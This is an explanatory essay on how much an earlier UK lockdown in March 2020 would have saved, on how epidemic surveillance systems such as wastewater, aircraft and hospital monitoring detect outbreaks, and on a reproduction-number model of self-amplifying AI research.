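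Knock and colleagues modelled care homes separately and estimated that they accounted for 28% of deaths up to 1 August. Infection in care homes kept rising after the lockdown had reduced it elsewhere. If acting a week earlier had prevented 70% of deaths elsewhere but none in care homes, total deaths would have fallen by 50%. Assuming no effect in care homes is extreme, since an earlier lockdown would surely have kept the virus out of some of them, but the calculation suggests that care homes could account for much of the gap between the two English studies.

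In the model, locking down a week later than 23 March raised deaths by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire. A 248% increase means about 3.5 times as many deaths, which is close to what the formula predicts. The proportional effect was smaller in London because its epidemic was further along. The epidemic in London and the South East had begun about two weeks before the rest of the country.

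Arnold and colleagues cite two other estimates, which help show how much the figures vary. Dagpunar found that acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths in the UK's first wave by 72%. In a simulation of 3,142 US counties, acting a week earlier reduced reported deaths up to 3 May by 54% nationally and by 86% in the New York area. The last column of the table shows the weekly growth at which the simple formula would give the same reduction.

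| Estimate | Outcome | Reduction from acting a week earlier | Equivalent growth in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, T = 4 days | Infections | 70% | 3.4-fold |
| Arnold and colleagues | Confirmed cases, England, to 1 June | 74% | 3.8-fold |
| Dagpunar | Deaths, UK, first wave | 72% | 3.6-fold |
| Knock and colleagues | Deaths, England, to 1 July | 47% | 1.9-fold |
| American county simulation | Reported deaths, US, to 3 May | 54% | 2.2-fold |
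| American county simulation | Reported deaths, New York area, to 3 May | 86% | 6.9-fold |

In the American simulation, acting two weeks earlier reduces national deaths by 89%. The second week removes about three quarters of the deaths that remain after the first, so a week's delay increased deaths by a larger proportion in early March than in the middle of the month. Results from Germany are similar to the higher British estimates. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a simulation in which introducing social distancing five days earlier or later changed total cases at least threefold, which corresponds to a doubling time of about three days.

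All these studies found that a week mattered a great deal. They don't support a single percentage, because the figure depends on what the researchers count, where, and up to what date.

### Which measures moved?

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented the figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator made clear that it was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about the timing of the lockdown. Its first objection was that the Inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" the 48% reduction, although any such figure depends on assumptions as well as data. The interval that Knock and colleagues calculated reflects only the uncertainty inside their model, not the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

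The other objection was that the 23,000 figure doesn't measure the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. The executive summary attributed the saving to a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had also moved the voluntary measures a week earlier. In the simulation, people in England were advised to keep their distance around 9 March and ordered to stay at home around 16 March. Knock and colleagues had not stated this explicitly in their paper.

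Arnold and colleagues also moved both measures, and their growth rates give an idea of how much this matters. If only the lockdown comes a week earlier and the voluntary measures keep their actual date, the fast growth of the first phase lasts as long as it really did. The earlier lockdown then removes only a week of the slower growth that followed. Across the five fitted versions of their model, which have slightly different dates and rates, confirmed cases up to 1 June fall by 33 to 43%, instead of 74%. The calculation is rough because it treats growth as changing abruptly on two dates, but it suggests that about half of the estimated benefit depends on people changing their behaviour before 16 March.

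Ben Connah, secretary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, replied on 19 February in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026). He accepted that "established" was "too definitive". He pointed out that the body of the 800-page report used more cautious wording, and announced stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He also wrote that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard, not on one model.

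His answer to the second objection is less convincing. He wrote that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position", because the paper had not made the point clear and the report had already explained that modelling is uncertain. But the report misdescribed the scenario, and using a more cautious verb does not correct that. The Inquiry's broader conclusion, that acting a week earlier would have saved many lives, still holds, but its figure of 23,000 for the lockdown alone is unsupported because nobody ran the model for that case.

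GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that other critics made a point similar to the regulator's first. They argued that the limits of modelling need to be made clear, and that the executive summary had failed to do this. Those limits cast more doubt on how many lives would have been saved than on whether any would have been. Several groups measured rapid growth in early March from different data, and a week of such growth multiplies the size of an epidemic regardless of what eventually ends it.

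### Were infections already falling?

A more fundamental criticism is that infections had peaked before the lockdown began. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, start from the delay between infection and death, typically about 23 days. Deaths were still rising on 23 March, but they reflected infections from weeks earlier and could not show whether infections were rising that day.

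Wood and colleagues worked backwards from daily hospital deaths. Using the distribution of times from infection to death, they looked for the smooth curve of daily infections that would best reproduce the deaths. As a check, they simulated deaths from that curve and compared them with the real ones. The curve for England peaked before the lockdown. A random survey of the English population gave a similar result. People with antibodies reported when their symptoms had started, and Wood and colleagues moved those dates back by 5.8 days, the average time from infection to symptoms.

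Knock and colleagues had found the opposite, with R above 1 and infections rising until the eve of the lockdown. Wood and colleagues blame the structure of the Knock model, which let the trend in transmission change only at 12 dates chosen to match government decisions. When they used a more flexible curve instead, the estimated peak in infections moved to before the lockdown. However, they also changed several other settings and used a simpler fitting method, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the flexible curve alone.

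Ferguson had already rejected a similar criticism of another of his group's analyses. He argued that the time from infection to death varies so much that even a sudden fall in infections produces a gradual change in deaths. That doesn't rebut Wood and colleagues, because their method includes this variation. Their smooth curve might blur a sudden collapse in infections and put the peak too early, but they tested for this and found the timing robust. The survey relies on people's memory of when they fell ill, and some had probably confused COVID-19 with another illness. Still, two quite different sources of data point to a peak before 23 March, and there is a serious case that infections were already falling by then.

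If it is right, the order to stay at home deserves less credit for ending the first wave, and issuing only that order a week earlier would have saved fewer lives. The lost week still mattered, because before the turn, infections were multiplying more than threefold a week. If people had changed their behaviour a week earlier, on government advice or on their own initiative, the epidemic would have peaked at a much lower level.

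Studies of other lockdowns show how much the effect of timing depends on what people are already doing. *Estimating time-dependent contact* simulated earlier dates for three lockdowns in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Most of the changes substantially reduced hospital admissions over the following 50 days. Moving the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect in either place, and contacts had already been falling before it began. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of American orders had a modest effect, about one day, on how long cases and deaths took to peak, though the effect was stronger in places that acted late. That study measured the date of the peak, however, and peaks on the same date can differ greatly in height.

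Wood and colleagues also applied their method to nine other European countries. Infections peaked at the time of a lockdown in only two cases, one in Belgium and one in Italy. In all the others, infections peaked before the lockdown or fell without one. Sweden never had a full stay-at-home lockdown, and it recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths in its first wave. An Imperial College model had projected about 35,000 with social distancing but no lockdown. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster but, given what lockdowns cost, they object to the belief that nothing less could have reversed the epidemic. They estimate that, for each year of life saved, Britain's measures cost more than ten times the £30,000 that its health service normally accepts.

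That is an argument against long lockdowns, not for acting late. By 1 June England had been in full lockdown for 69 days. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if both sets of measures had started a week earlier, daily cases would have reached the same level after 35 days of lockdown. The Inquiry concluded that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. If so, the lost week led to several more weeks of restrictions, as well as more deaths.

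### Not seeing and not deciding

Decision makers lost some of the time because they did not know how far the virus had spread, and some because they did not act once they knew. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes their lack of knowledge to limited testing and inadequate surveillance. It states that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. The voluntary measures came three days after that date and the lockdown ten days after it. At a doubling time of 4 days, infections would grow 1.7-fold in three days and, if nothing slowed them, 5.7-fold in ten.

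These dates help divide the avoidable cases by cause. Ministers could have ordered a lockdown on 16 March using what they knew on 13 March, so the failure to do so was a delay in deciding. Introducing voluntary measures on 9 March would have required either better surveillance or a willingness to act on weaker evidence. In the calculation based on Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving the lockdown alone reduced cases by 33 to 43%, and moving both measures reduced them by 74%. By this rough estimate, about half of the avoidable cases resulted from indecision after 13 March, and the rest from not seeing the outbreak, or not trusting the signs of it, before then.

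Britain could have measured the epidemic better. Its laboratories could process about 1,500 tests a day on 11 March and more than 6,000 by 20 March, but no study tested a random sample of the population until 25 April. Wood and colleagues argue that even a hastily organised survey would have been better than none. An early survey using a full day's capacity of 1,500 tests could have ruled out only a prevalence above 0.2%, or about 110,000 people in England, even if it had found nobody infected. Repeated surveys would have shown growth sooner than a single one, but they would have taken tests away from hospital patients.

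Scientists knew some of what the government needed well before it affected policy. On 11 February, Ferguson's group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die. The committee of modellers that advised the government did not include such estimates in its joint statement until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable figures from several independent groups. Waiting for them protects against one group's error, but here it caused a delay of almost three weeks. The number of lives lost to that delay is hard to estimate, because the figure concerned how deadly the virus was, not how many people in Britain had it.

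Ferguson gives several reasons why the advisers were slow to recommend drastic measures. Nobody had planned for restrictions on that scale, and the advisers wanted more certainty before recommending something that would do enormous social and economic harm. The government had also not told them its objectives. He thinks they might have reached their conclusion a little faster if they had known that keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed was a firm objective. They had also adopted his group's fatality estimate as a "reasonable worst case", which made it sound unlikely, when he considered it realistic. Ferguson took part in these discussions and is defending his group's work, but his account fits the Inquiry's criticism that the government had not set clear objectives.

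Poor intuition may have added to the delay. Arnold and colleagues suggest that politicians and the public underestimate exponential growth, and that a habit of waiting to see what happens, which works well for many routine problems, is harmful in an epidemic. Suppose an official sees cases rise from 100 to 200 in four days and expects another 100 every four days. The official would predict 550 cases two weeks later, but if cases keep doubling every four days, there will be about 2,260. After the first four days of waiting, the forecast is only a quarter too low, 300 cases against 400, and the official could easily attribute the gap to noisy data.

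## What makes an epidemic surveillance system detect sooner?

The outbreaks of 2020 and 2026 went unseen for weeks because health workers tested the wrong people or used the wrong test. Better design can prevent such failures, but most improvements cost money and some work against each other. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived a formula that shows how the main choices combine. Suppose that an outbreak begins in a community the system covers. The system catches each infected person with probability p and raises the alarm after finding d cases. It learns of each case g generations of infection late, because people take time to fall ill and laboratories take time to report. With a reproduction number R, the number of people infected by the time of the alarm is roughly:

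C = d × R^g / p

Suppose a disease has an R of 2.5 and puts 3% of infected people in hospital. A system that tests every hospital patient, waits for three cases and has a delay of two generations will raise the alarm at about 625 infections. Testing only half the patients doubles that number, and so does waiting for six cases. One more generation of delay multiplies it by 2.5.

### Whom to sample, and how often

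A surveillance system can take swabs or blood from individuals, or it can sample what people leave behind in sewage and air. Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* weighs these options for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that develops ways to detect pathogens nobody is looking for. The cost of swabbing rises roughly in proportion to the number of people swabbed, while one sample from a sewage treatment plant can cover a whole city for about the same price as a sample from a single building. Sewage sampling also raises fewer medical privacy problems. But a swab from an infected person contains far more of the pathogen, and it identifies someone doctors can examine and isolate, whereas a positive sewage sample shows only that somebody in the area is infected.

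A larger catchment, meaning the group of people who contribute to a sample, is not always better. Bradshaw shows this with a simple model in which a laboratory pools genetic material from many people and sequences a billion fragments, called reads. One in a million of the reads from an infected person comes from the pathogen, and the system needs more than 20 pathogen reads to identify a threat. If 1% of people are infected, a very large pool yields 10 pathogen reads on average, and only about one such pool in 600 exceeds 20. Among pools of 25 people, 22% contain at least one infected person, who supplies 40 pathogen reads, so a small pool is much more likely to reveal the pathogen. If 5% of people are infected, the large pool does better. It yields about 50 pathogen reads and almost always succeeds, while 28% of the small pools contain nobody infected.

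How often to sample depends mainly on how fast the outbreak may grow. Weekly sampling adds 3.5 days of delay on average compared with continuous sampling. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every 4 days grows by about 80%, while one that doubles every 4 weeks grows by 9%. More frequent sampling costs more even with the same total number of reads, because the laboratory must prepare each sample separately.

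### Would monitoring have found COVID-19 sooner in Wuhan?

Liu and colleagues simulated three surveillance systems that Wuhan could have had before the pandemic. In the first, hospitals tested patients with severe signs of infection for whole families of viruses, such as coronaviruses. The second tested sewage at treatment plants every day. The third tested passengers with symptoms on incoming international flights. Each simulated outbreak grew from one infected person until the system had found enough cases and the test results had come back.

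For comparison, they used published estimates of how many people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 29 December 2019, when local health authorities received the first report of a cluster of pneumonia cases.

| System | Average infections at detection | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual detection | 3,413 | 161 |
| Hospital monitoring | 2,292 | 76 |
| Wastewater monitoring | 4,575 | 523 |
| Air travel monitoring | No improvement on actual detection | |

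Hospital monitoring would have found the outbreak about three days (0.43 weeks) earlier. The gain is small because Wuhan's doctors noticed the cluster fairly quickly. To make their model reproduce the actual detection, Liu and colleagues had to assume that ordinary medical practice was two thirds as likely to catch a case as systematic testing. Raising that chance by half speeds up detection by only a little more than half a doubling time.

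Even those three days are less certain than they look. The difference from actual detection is highly significant statistically, but the test accounts only for random variation between runs of the model, whose effect shrinks with more runs. When Liu and colleagues used the model to predict when each American state would find its first case, the predictions were off by 0.97 weeks on average, more than twice the gain they report for Wuhan. The ranking of the systems is better supported than the exact gain, because a more complex model gave the same order in 29 of 30 comparisons across five diseases.

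Wastewater testing did badly partly because each of Wuhan's treatment plants serves so many people, about 650,000 in the simulation. A sewage test responds to the share of people infected, so a larger catchment needs more infections to trigger it. In catchments of fewer than 480,000 people, sewage would have revealed the virus before doctors did. The median catchment worldwide has only 30,000 people. But Liu and colleagues assume the system already covers the place where the outbreak starts, and covering a large city with plants of that size would take dozens of them.

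The best system also depends on the disease. Hospital monitoring works well for Ebola because most patients become very ill. Polio infects many people without making them sick, and wastewater monitoring could find an outbreak at about half the size it would otherwise reach. Hospital monitoring could detect HIV, which can go unnoticed for years, 110 weeks sooner.

### Sewage from aircraft

The air travel system in the Wuhan study failed because few people fly while they are visibly ill. Toilet waste from aircraft can reveal infected passengers who feel well. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network of 20 large airports that test this waste. In its model of global travel, a respiratory disease starts with 20 infected people, and infections double about every 3.4 days. The network detects 16% of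 the infected passengers who land at its airports on international flights, which would require sampling roughly half of those flights.

The time to first detection varied greatly with the origin of the outbreak. It averaged 14.2 days for an outbreak starting in Geneva and 66.5 days for one starting in Kalemie, in the DRC, and was around 100 days for parts of Central Africa. Few people fly abroad from these places, and sometimes the disease has to take hold in a second city before a traveller carries it to a monitored airport. Wherever the outbreak began, the network found it after a few dozen infected people had travelled abroad. The system therefore gives other countries a fairly consistent warning, but an outbreak in a poorly connected place can grow very large at home before it is detected.

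Adding airports to the network soon stops helping much. A network of 20 was about 20% slower than one that included every international airport, and doubling it to 40 cut detection time by less than 10%. Location matters more if the designers care about a particular region. When St-Onge and colleagues optimised the network for outbreaks starting in Africa, it shifted towards African and European airports, and Paris Charles de Gaulle became the second most useful site.

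They also estimated when the network would have found the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the British government reported on 14 December 2020. With 16% of infected passengers detected, the median detection date was 29 October, more than six weeks earlier. With 4% detected, it was 13 November. The fourfold drop in sensitivity thus delayed detection by 15 days, or about two doubling times, since the simulation's values of R and generation time imply a doubling time of 6 to 8 days.

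Six weeks may overstate the practical gain. A laboratory that found Alpha in October would have seen one more variant among many, and someone would still have had to notice that it was spreading faster than the others. The model leaves out false positives, such as those from waste tanks that crews did not clean between flights. It also omits doctors, who would probably notice a large outbreak of severe disease at its source before airport monitoring detected it. Aircraft monitoring is therefore most useful for infections that look ordinary to a doctor, as Alpha did, or for countries that cannot rely on prompt reports from elsewhere.

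### How much sequencing does early detection take?

The airport simulations modeled the detection of variants of a known virus. Metagenomic sequencing can find an unknown virus, but nearly all the reads from sewage come from other organisms, so the number of reads largely determines how early the system can detect the virus.

Suppose that infections double every week, that 100 reads from a pathogen raise a flag, and that one read in ten million comes from the pathogen in a week when 1% of the population catches it. The goal is to raise the flag by the time 1% of the population has ever caught it. Half of those infections happened in the latest week, a quarter in the week before, and so on. Together, these weeks produce as many pathogen reads as a single week in which 1% of the population catches it. To collect 100 of them, the laboratory must sequence 100 × 10,000,000 reads a week, which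 is a billion. About 50 of the 100 arrive in the last week.

With 4 billion reads a week, the laboratory would reach 100 pathogen reads when 0.25% of the population had caught the disease. Going from 0.25% to 1% takes two doublings, so with four times the sequencing, the laboratory would detect the disease two weeks earlier. Detecting it another two weeks earlier would take 16 billion reads a week.

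The example's assumption of one read in ten million is towards the optimistic end of the range that Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. They compared sequencing data from four earlier studies with local infection rates, and estimated that when 1% of people catch COVID-19 in a week, the virus accounts for between 0.004 and 2.4 reads in every ten million. With the same threshold of 100 reads and the same 1% target, the required sequencing ran from 430 million to 260 billion reads a week. They suspect that differences between sewer systems and laboratory methods explain much of this variation, which spans a factor of about 600.

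They used these numbers to calculate the yearly cost for a single site, including laboratory processing and sequencing. The estimates for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 are based on three American studies, led by Crits-Christoph, Rothman and Spurbeck. Two of those studies also used enrichment, in which molecular probes capture the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing.

| Data from | Detection at 1% cumulative incidence | Detection at 0.01% | At 1%, with enrichment | At 0.01%, with enrichment |
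|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 | $69,100 |
| Rothman | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $101,000 | $287,000 |
| Spurbeck | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | No data | No data |

Lowering the target from 1% to 0.01% requires a hundred times as many reads. In the first two rows, the cost without enrichment rises only 14-fold and 29-fold, because sequencing is cheaper per read in bulk. With a doubling time of 4 days, the extra spending leads to detection 27 days earlier. Pathogens that spread through faeces are easier to find. For a virus like norovirus, the yearly cost at the 1% target was between $52,200 and $141,000.

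### Known pathogens or anything new

A health agency should hesitate to plan around the lower costs the table shows for enrichment, because the probes have to match the virus and the results varied widely between the two studies. The commercial kit in these studies covers about 40 respiratory viruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, but a laboratory with a similar kit in 2019 would have had no probes designed for that virus. The kit does not cover norovirus, whose estimated share of reads in the enriched samples fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other. Even for the COVID-19 virus, enrichment increased the share of reads 65-fold in one study and 750,000-fold in the other, and Grimm and colleagues could not explain the difference.

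The Ebola test in Bunia was an extreme case of the same trade-off, since it was convenient and effective for one species and useless for another. The trade-off also applies to software that searches sequencing data. A program can compare reads with known dangerous viruses or look for signs of genetic engineering. Bradshaw calls these methods static, because they can work on a single sample. They should produce relatively few false alarms, but they miss any threat that lacks the features they look for, and someone could design a pathogen to evade them. A program can instead look for any sequence that becomes more common over time. A pathogen can hardly evade this method and still cause an epidemic. But harmless organisms also become more common at times, which can cause false alarms, and the method needs frequent samples from a stable catchment.

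### How fast results return

If results in the sequencing example come back a week late, 2% of the population will have caught the disease by the time the system flags it. The laboratory could still meet its 1% target by doubling the number of reads. In general, the number of reads has to increase by the same factor as the outbreak grows during the delay, so a week's delay requires 3.4 times as many reads when infections double every four days, but only 1.2 times as many when they double every four weeks.

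A system that responds to current infections, such as one that counts new hospital patients, tolerates delay better. Jeff Kaufman, who also worked on the study of sequencing costs, shows why in *Weekly Incidence Including Delay* (2023). When 1% of people have been infected, an epidemic that doubles every three days is infecting 0.23% of the population a day. That is nine times the signal from one that doubles every four weeks, which is infecting only 0.025% a day because its infections are spread over a much longer period. If the information is eleven days old, the two signals are almost equal, at 0.018% for the fast epidemic and 0.019% for the slow one. So a system sensitive enough to catch the slow epidemic in time will also catch the fast one, even with a delay of nearly eleven days.

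Kaufman adds that the response has to fit into the same eleven days, and that fast epidemics need a faster response. He also expects detection by sewage sequencing to depend on the total number of pathogen reads so far, in which case delay matters much more, as in the example.

### Alarms that look for growth

The systems described so far raise the alarm when a count reaches a fixed level, which works poorly when the normal level is unknown or keeps changing. An alarm can instead respond to growth. *Quickest Detection and Forecast of Pandemic Outbreaks* (2021) describes such an alarm for COVID-19, based on the ratio by which infections change from day to day. A ratio above 1 means that the epidemic is growing, but the ratio fluctuates so much that a single high value is weak evidence of growth. The alarm therefore accumulates evidence over several days. It takes a few days to recognise a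 new wave, and the risk of a false alarm falls exponentially with the delay accepted.

The standard way to build up such evidence is the cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM. It keeps a running score, S, that starts at zero. For each new reading, the observer calculates the evidence Z, which is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that reading if an outbreak has begun, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. The update rule is:

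new S = max(0, old S + Z)

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold, b. Suppose that daily readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that an outbreak raises the average to 1. The evidence from a reading x is x − 0.5. Successive readings of 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4 bring S to 0, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.5. A single high reading can't trigger the alarm unless it is extreme, but several moderately high ones can. S never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not make the test slower to respond to a later outbreak.

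The alarm threshold, b, determines how many false alarms to accept. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b readings. A threshold of 6.9 therefore gives, on average, at most about one false alarm per 1,000 readings, or one in nearly three years of daily data. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) used the same threshold to detect arriving aircraft in data from 35 flights. One flight set off a false alarm, and the average delay for the others was 10.8 seconds.

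In the example with daily readings, the score rises by an average of 0.5 a day once the outbreak begins and reaches 6.9 after 14 days. If the observer will accept only one false alarm in a million days, the threshold must be 13.8, and detection takes 28 days. When the signal rises once and then stays level, delay grows in proportion to the threshold.

Because an epidemic signal keeps rising, a strict threshold adds much less delay than it would if the signal jumped once and stayed level. With constant noise, the average evidence from one reading is half the square of the signal's excess over normal, where the excess is measured in standard deviations, so doubling the excess quadruples the evidence. In the table, the signal normally averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. It then either jumps to 2 and stays there, or starts doubling every 4 days. The last two columns give the number of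 daily readings needed for the average evidence to add up to the threshold.

| Average days to a false alarm, at least | Threshold b | Readings needed, steady signal | Readings needed, signal doubling every 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 | 9 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 28 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 42 | 11 |

For high thresholds, Liang and colleagues give a formula for the delay with a growing signal. If T is the doubling time and m is the normal signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, it can be written as:

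delay ≈ T/(2 ln 2) × ln(2b/m²)

Doubling the threshold delays detection by about half a doubling time, or 2 days in this example. The threshold is the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of that time. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore delays detection by only a day or two.

This matters for sequencing, where a laboratory may track a million sequences at once. If each one caused a false alarm every 1,000 days, the laboratory would have 1,000 false alarms a day. To have only one false alarm every 1,000 days overall, the laboratory must limit each sequence to one every billion days. According to the table, that stricter standard delays detection by two more days for a growing signal and four more weeks for a steady one.

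These figures are for an ideal case. Real counts usually become noisier as they rise, so the evidence grows more slowly than in the table, though still exponentially. The simple update rule also fails for a growing signal, because the signal's expected size depends on when the outbreak started. Liang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate sum for each possible starting day within a recent window and use the largest. When the growth rate is unknown, they also estimate it from the data.

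They applied it to daily COVID-19 cases in New York City and two American counties from mid-June 2021. The score stayed near zero until a new wave began, then rose almost vertically and crossed the threshold around late July. The alarm was easy to read, but the example does not show how soon it came after each wave began, because there was no independent date for the start of each wave.

A higher threshold protects only against random noise. If a harmless virus becomes more common every autumn, its growth is real, and the test will correctly flag it. Staff then have to investigate whether it is dangerous, so the number of alarms a system can tolerate depends on how many investigations they can carry out.

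### Is early detection worth having without a response?

Liu and colleagues conclude that none of their three systems would have changed the course of COVID-19. They stress that early detection helps only if it leads to a coordinated early response. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, 25 days after the first report to its health authorities. Hospital monitoring could have produced that report three days earlier, but the lockdown would not necessarily have come three days sooner.

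An early signal may also be weak. Suppose a sewage laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus five days before doctors notice a cluster of patients. If scientists then need a week to establish that the virus makes people ill, the doctors will have raised the alarm first. Bradshaw accepts that governments may trust evidence from patients more than evidence from sewage, and that a system is useless if nobody heeds its warnings. He suggests using cheap sampling of large populations to trigger more targeted testing, which could supply the missing evidence. That testing also takes time, so health agencies would need to plan it in advance.

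Bradshaw nevertheless argues that even late detection has great value. His project mainly concerns pathogens that could infect much of the population before anyone noticed, for example because symptoms take years to appear. Without a surveillance system, doctors would need much more than a few extra days to find such a pathogen. If a system detected it when one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, had been infected, nearly everyone else could still benefit from protective equipment and isolation, and work on treatments and vaccines could start months or years sooner.

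The strength of this argument depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. If growth does not slow down, going from 1% of the population infected to 50% takes 5.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 4 days, that leaves 23 days, which is enough to restrict contact but not to develop a vaccine. At a doubling time of six months, it leaves almost three years. Liu and colleagues found the same contrast, with a gain of three days for COVID-19 and about two years for HIV. Their doubts about early detection are well founded for a disease that spreads fast and soon fills hospitals, while Bradshaw's case is strongest for a slow disease that does not soon fill them.

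## Does AI research capability grow like an epidemic?

A missed research capability compounds only if better AI speeds up AI research by more than the rising difficulty of that research slows it down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number. It is the closest formal parallel to the R of an epidemic, and some of the formulas are identical. Nobody has yet measured the quantities in it directly, so the evidence from AI companies has to be read with some care.

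### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev measures capability, x, by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. When that cost falls by 1%, x rises by about 0.01. The reproduction number is:

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is the increase in research productivity that better AI would bring if nothing limited the effect. If a is 3, AI that does the tasks 1% more cheaply would make later research 3% more productive.

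χ (chi) is the share that makes it through the development pipeline. Someone has to review AI-written code, experiments need computing time, and an improvement counts only once it reaches a successor system. Burtsev stresses that χ does not measure autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory with many human reviewers if they work efficiently, and low in a fully automated workflow if most of its output fails testing.

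Finally, σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each advance lowers the return on further work.

Suppose χ = 0.5, a = 3 and σ = 1. A 1% gain in capability could make research 3% more productive, and half of that, 1.5%, gets through the pipeline. The same gain makes further progress 1% harder. R is therefore 1.5, and each gain leads to a larger one. If slower review cut χ to 0.3, R would be 0.9 and each gain would lead to a smaller one.

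Feedback also takes time, because a better model has to help build its successor before the successor can help with anything. Burtsev assumes a delay, τ (tau), of half a year. When research runs very fast, a small gain is multiplied by R once per delay, so it grows at a rate of:

ln(R)/τ = ln(1.5)/0.5 = 0.81 per year

Epidemiologists use the same formula for an outbreak in which each infection occurs exactly one generation time after the one that caused it. With an R of 1.5, doubling takes 1.7 generations in both cases, or about 8.5 days for a disease with a generation time of 5 days and about 10 months for AI research with a delay of half a year. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips can bring the growth rate closer to the limit of 0.81 per year, but only a higher R or a shorter development cycle can raise that limit.

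### What grows at this rate

The figure of 0.81 is the growth rate of a small extra gain, not of capability itself. If one of two identical laboratories finds an improvement that puts it 1% ahead, then at the limiting rate its lead grows to 2.25% after a year, or two development cycles. The pace at which both laboratories advance also depends on their staff, money and chips. With an R of 0.5, the lead would shrink towards zero even if both were advancing very quickly.

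An epidemic with R below 1 dies out unless travellers keep bringing in new infections. Human research is like a steady stream of such travellers, so AI capability keeps rising as long as people keep improving it, whether or not each gain reproduces itself.

The speed of progress therefore doesn't establish whether AI research is in a self-amplifying regime, in which each gain in research capability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. As R passes 1, the growth rate of a small gain rises smoothly from zero, so no jump would show up on a chart. The table gives solutions of Burtsev's equation for the example above, varying only the pace of research, with R fixed at 1.5 and the delay at half a year.

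| Yearly fall in the cost of the research tasks | Time for a small gain to double |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 years |
| 50% | 3 years |
| 90% | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 13 months |
| Limit for very fast research | 10 months |

In the first row, a laboratory could be in the self-amplifying regime for a decade and look much like any other. An observer who waits for visible acceleration relies on a late sign, like a health official who waits for the hospitals to fill. Burtsev concludes that observers cannot tell the regime from the slope of a benchmark and need to know how strongly each gain feeds into the next.

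### Laboratories that share improvements

Laboratories read each other's papers, use each other's software and hire each other's staff, so a gain at one can raise productivity at another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and also pick up half of each other's gains. If both start with a gain of 1, each has a gain of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 after one cycle. Together they are self-amplifying, although neither would be on its own. Similarly, a disease that would die out in either of two neighbouring towns alone can persist if residents of each infect enough people in the other.

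Burtsev simulated how long several groups of competing developers would take to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better. In an open research community, where every developer had an R below 1 but they shared improvements freely, this took 2.8 years. It took 6.1 years among closed laboratories that shared little, even though the leader began with an R of exactly 1 and research effort was 25% higher.

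The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism means that an evaluator who studied one company and correctly found an R below 1 could still miss self-amplification across the industry.

### The same threshold in economic terms

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related condition from the economics of innovation. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance. Efficiency feeds back on itself in two ways. Past improvements make further ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements.

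They measure each loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement that follows from a 1% rise in efficiency. If the two elasticities add up to more than 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising even without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless people and chips keep increasing.

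The two conditions coincide if x in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and the delay is ignored. Suppose the first loop has an elasticity of 0.4 and the second, which runs through AI capability, has an elasticity of 0.9. The total is 1.3, above the threshold. In Burtsev's terms, σ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and χa is 0.9, so R is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Estimates of one quantity can therefore serve as estimates of the other.

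An outbreak with a constant R above 1 grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays the same. Algorithmic efficiency, however, grows exponentially when R is exactly 1, and its doubling time shortens when R is above 1. In that case, assuming a fixed doubling time would understate how much efficiency grows during a delay in detection.

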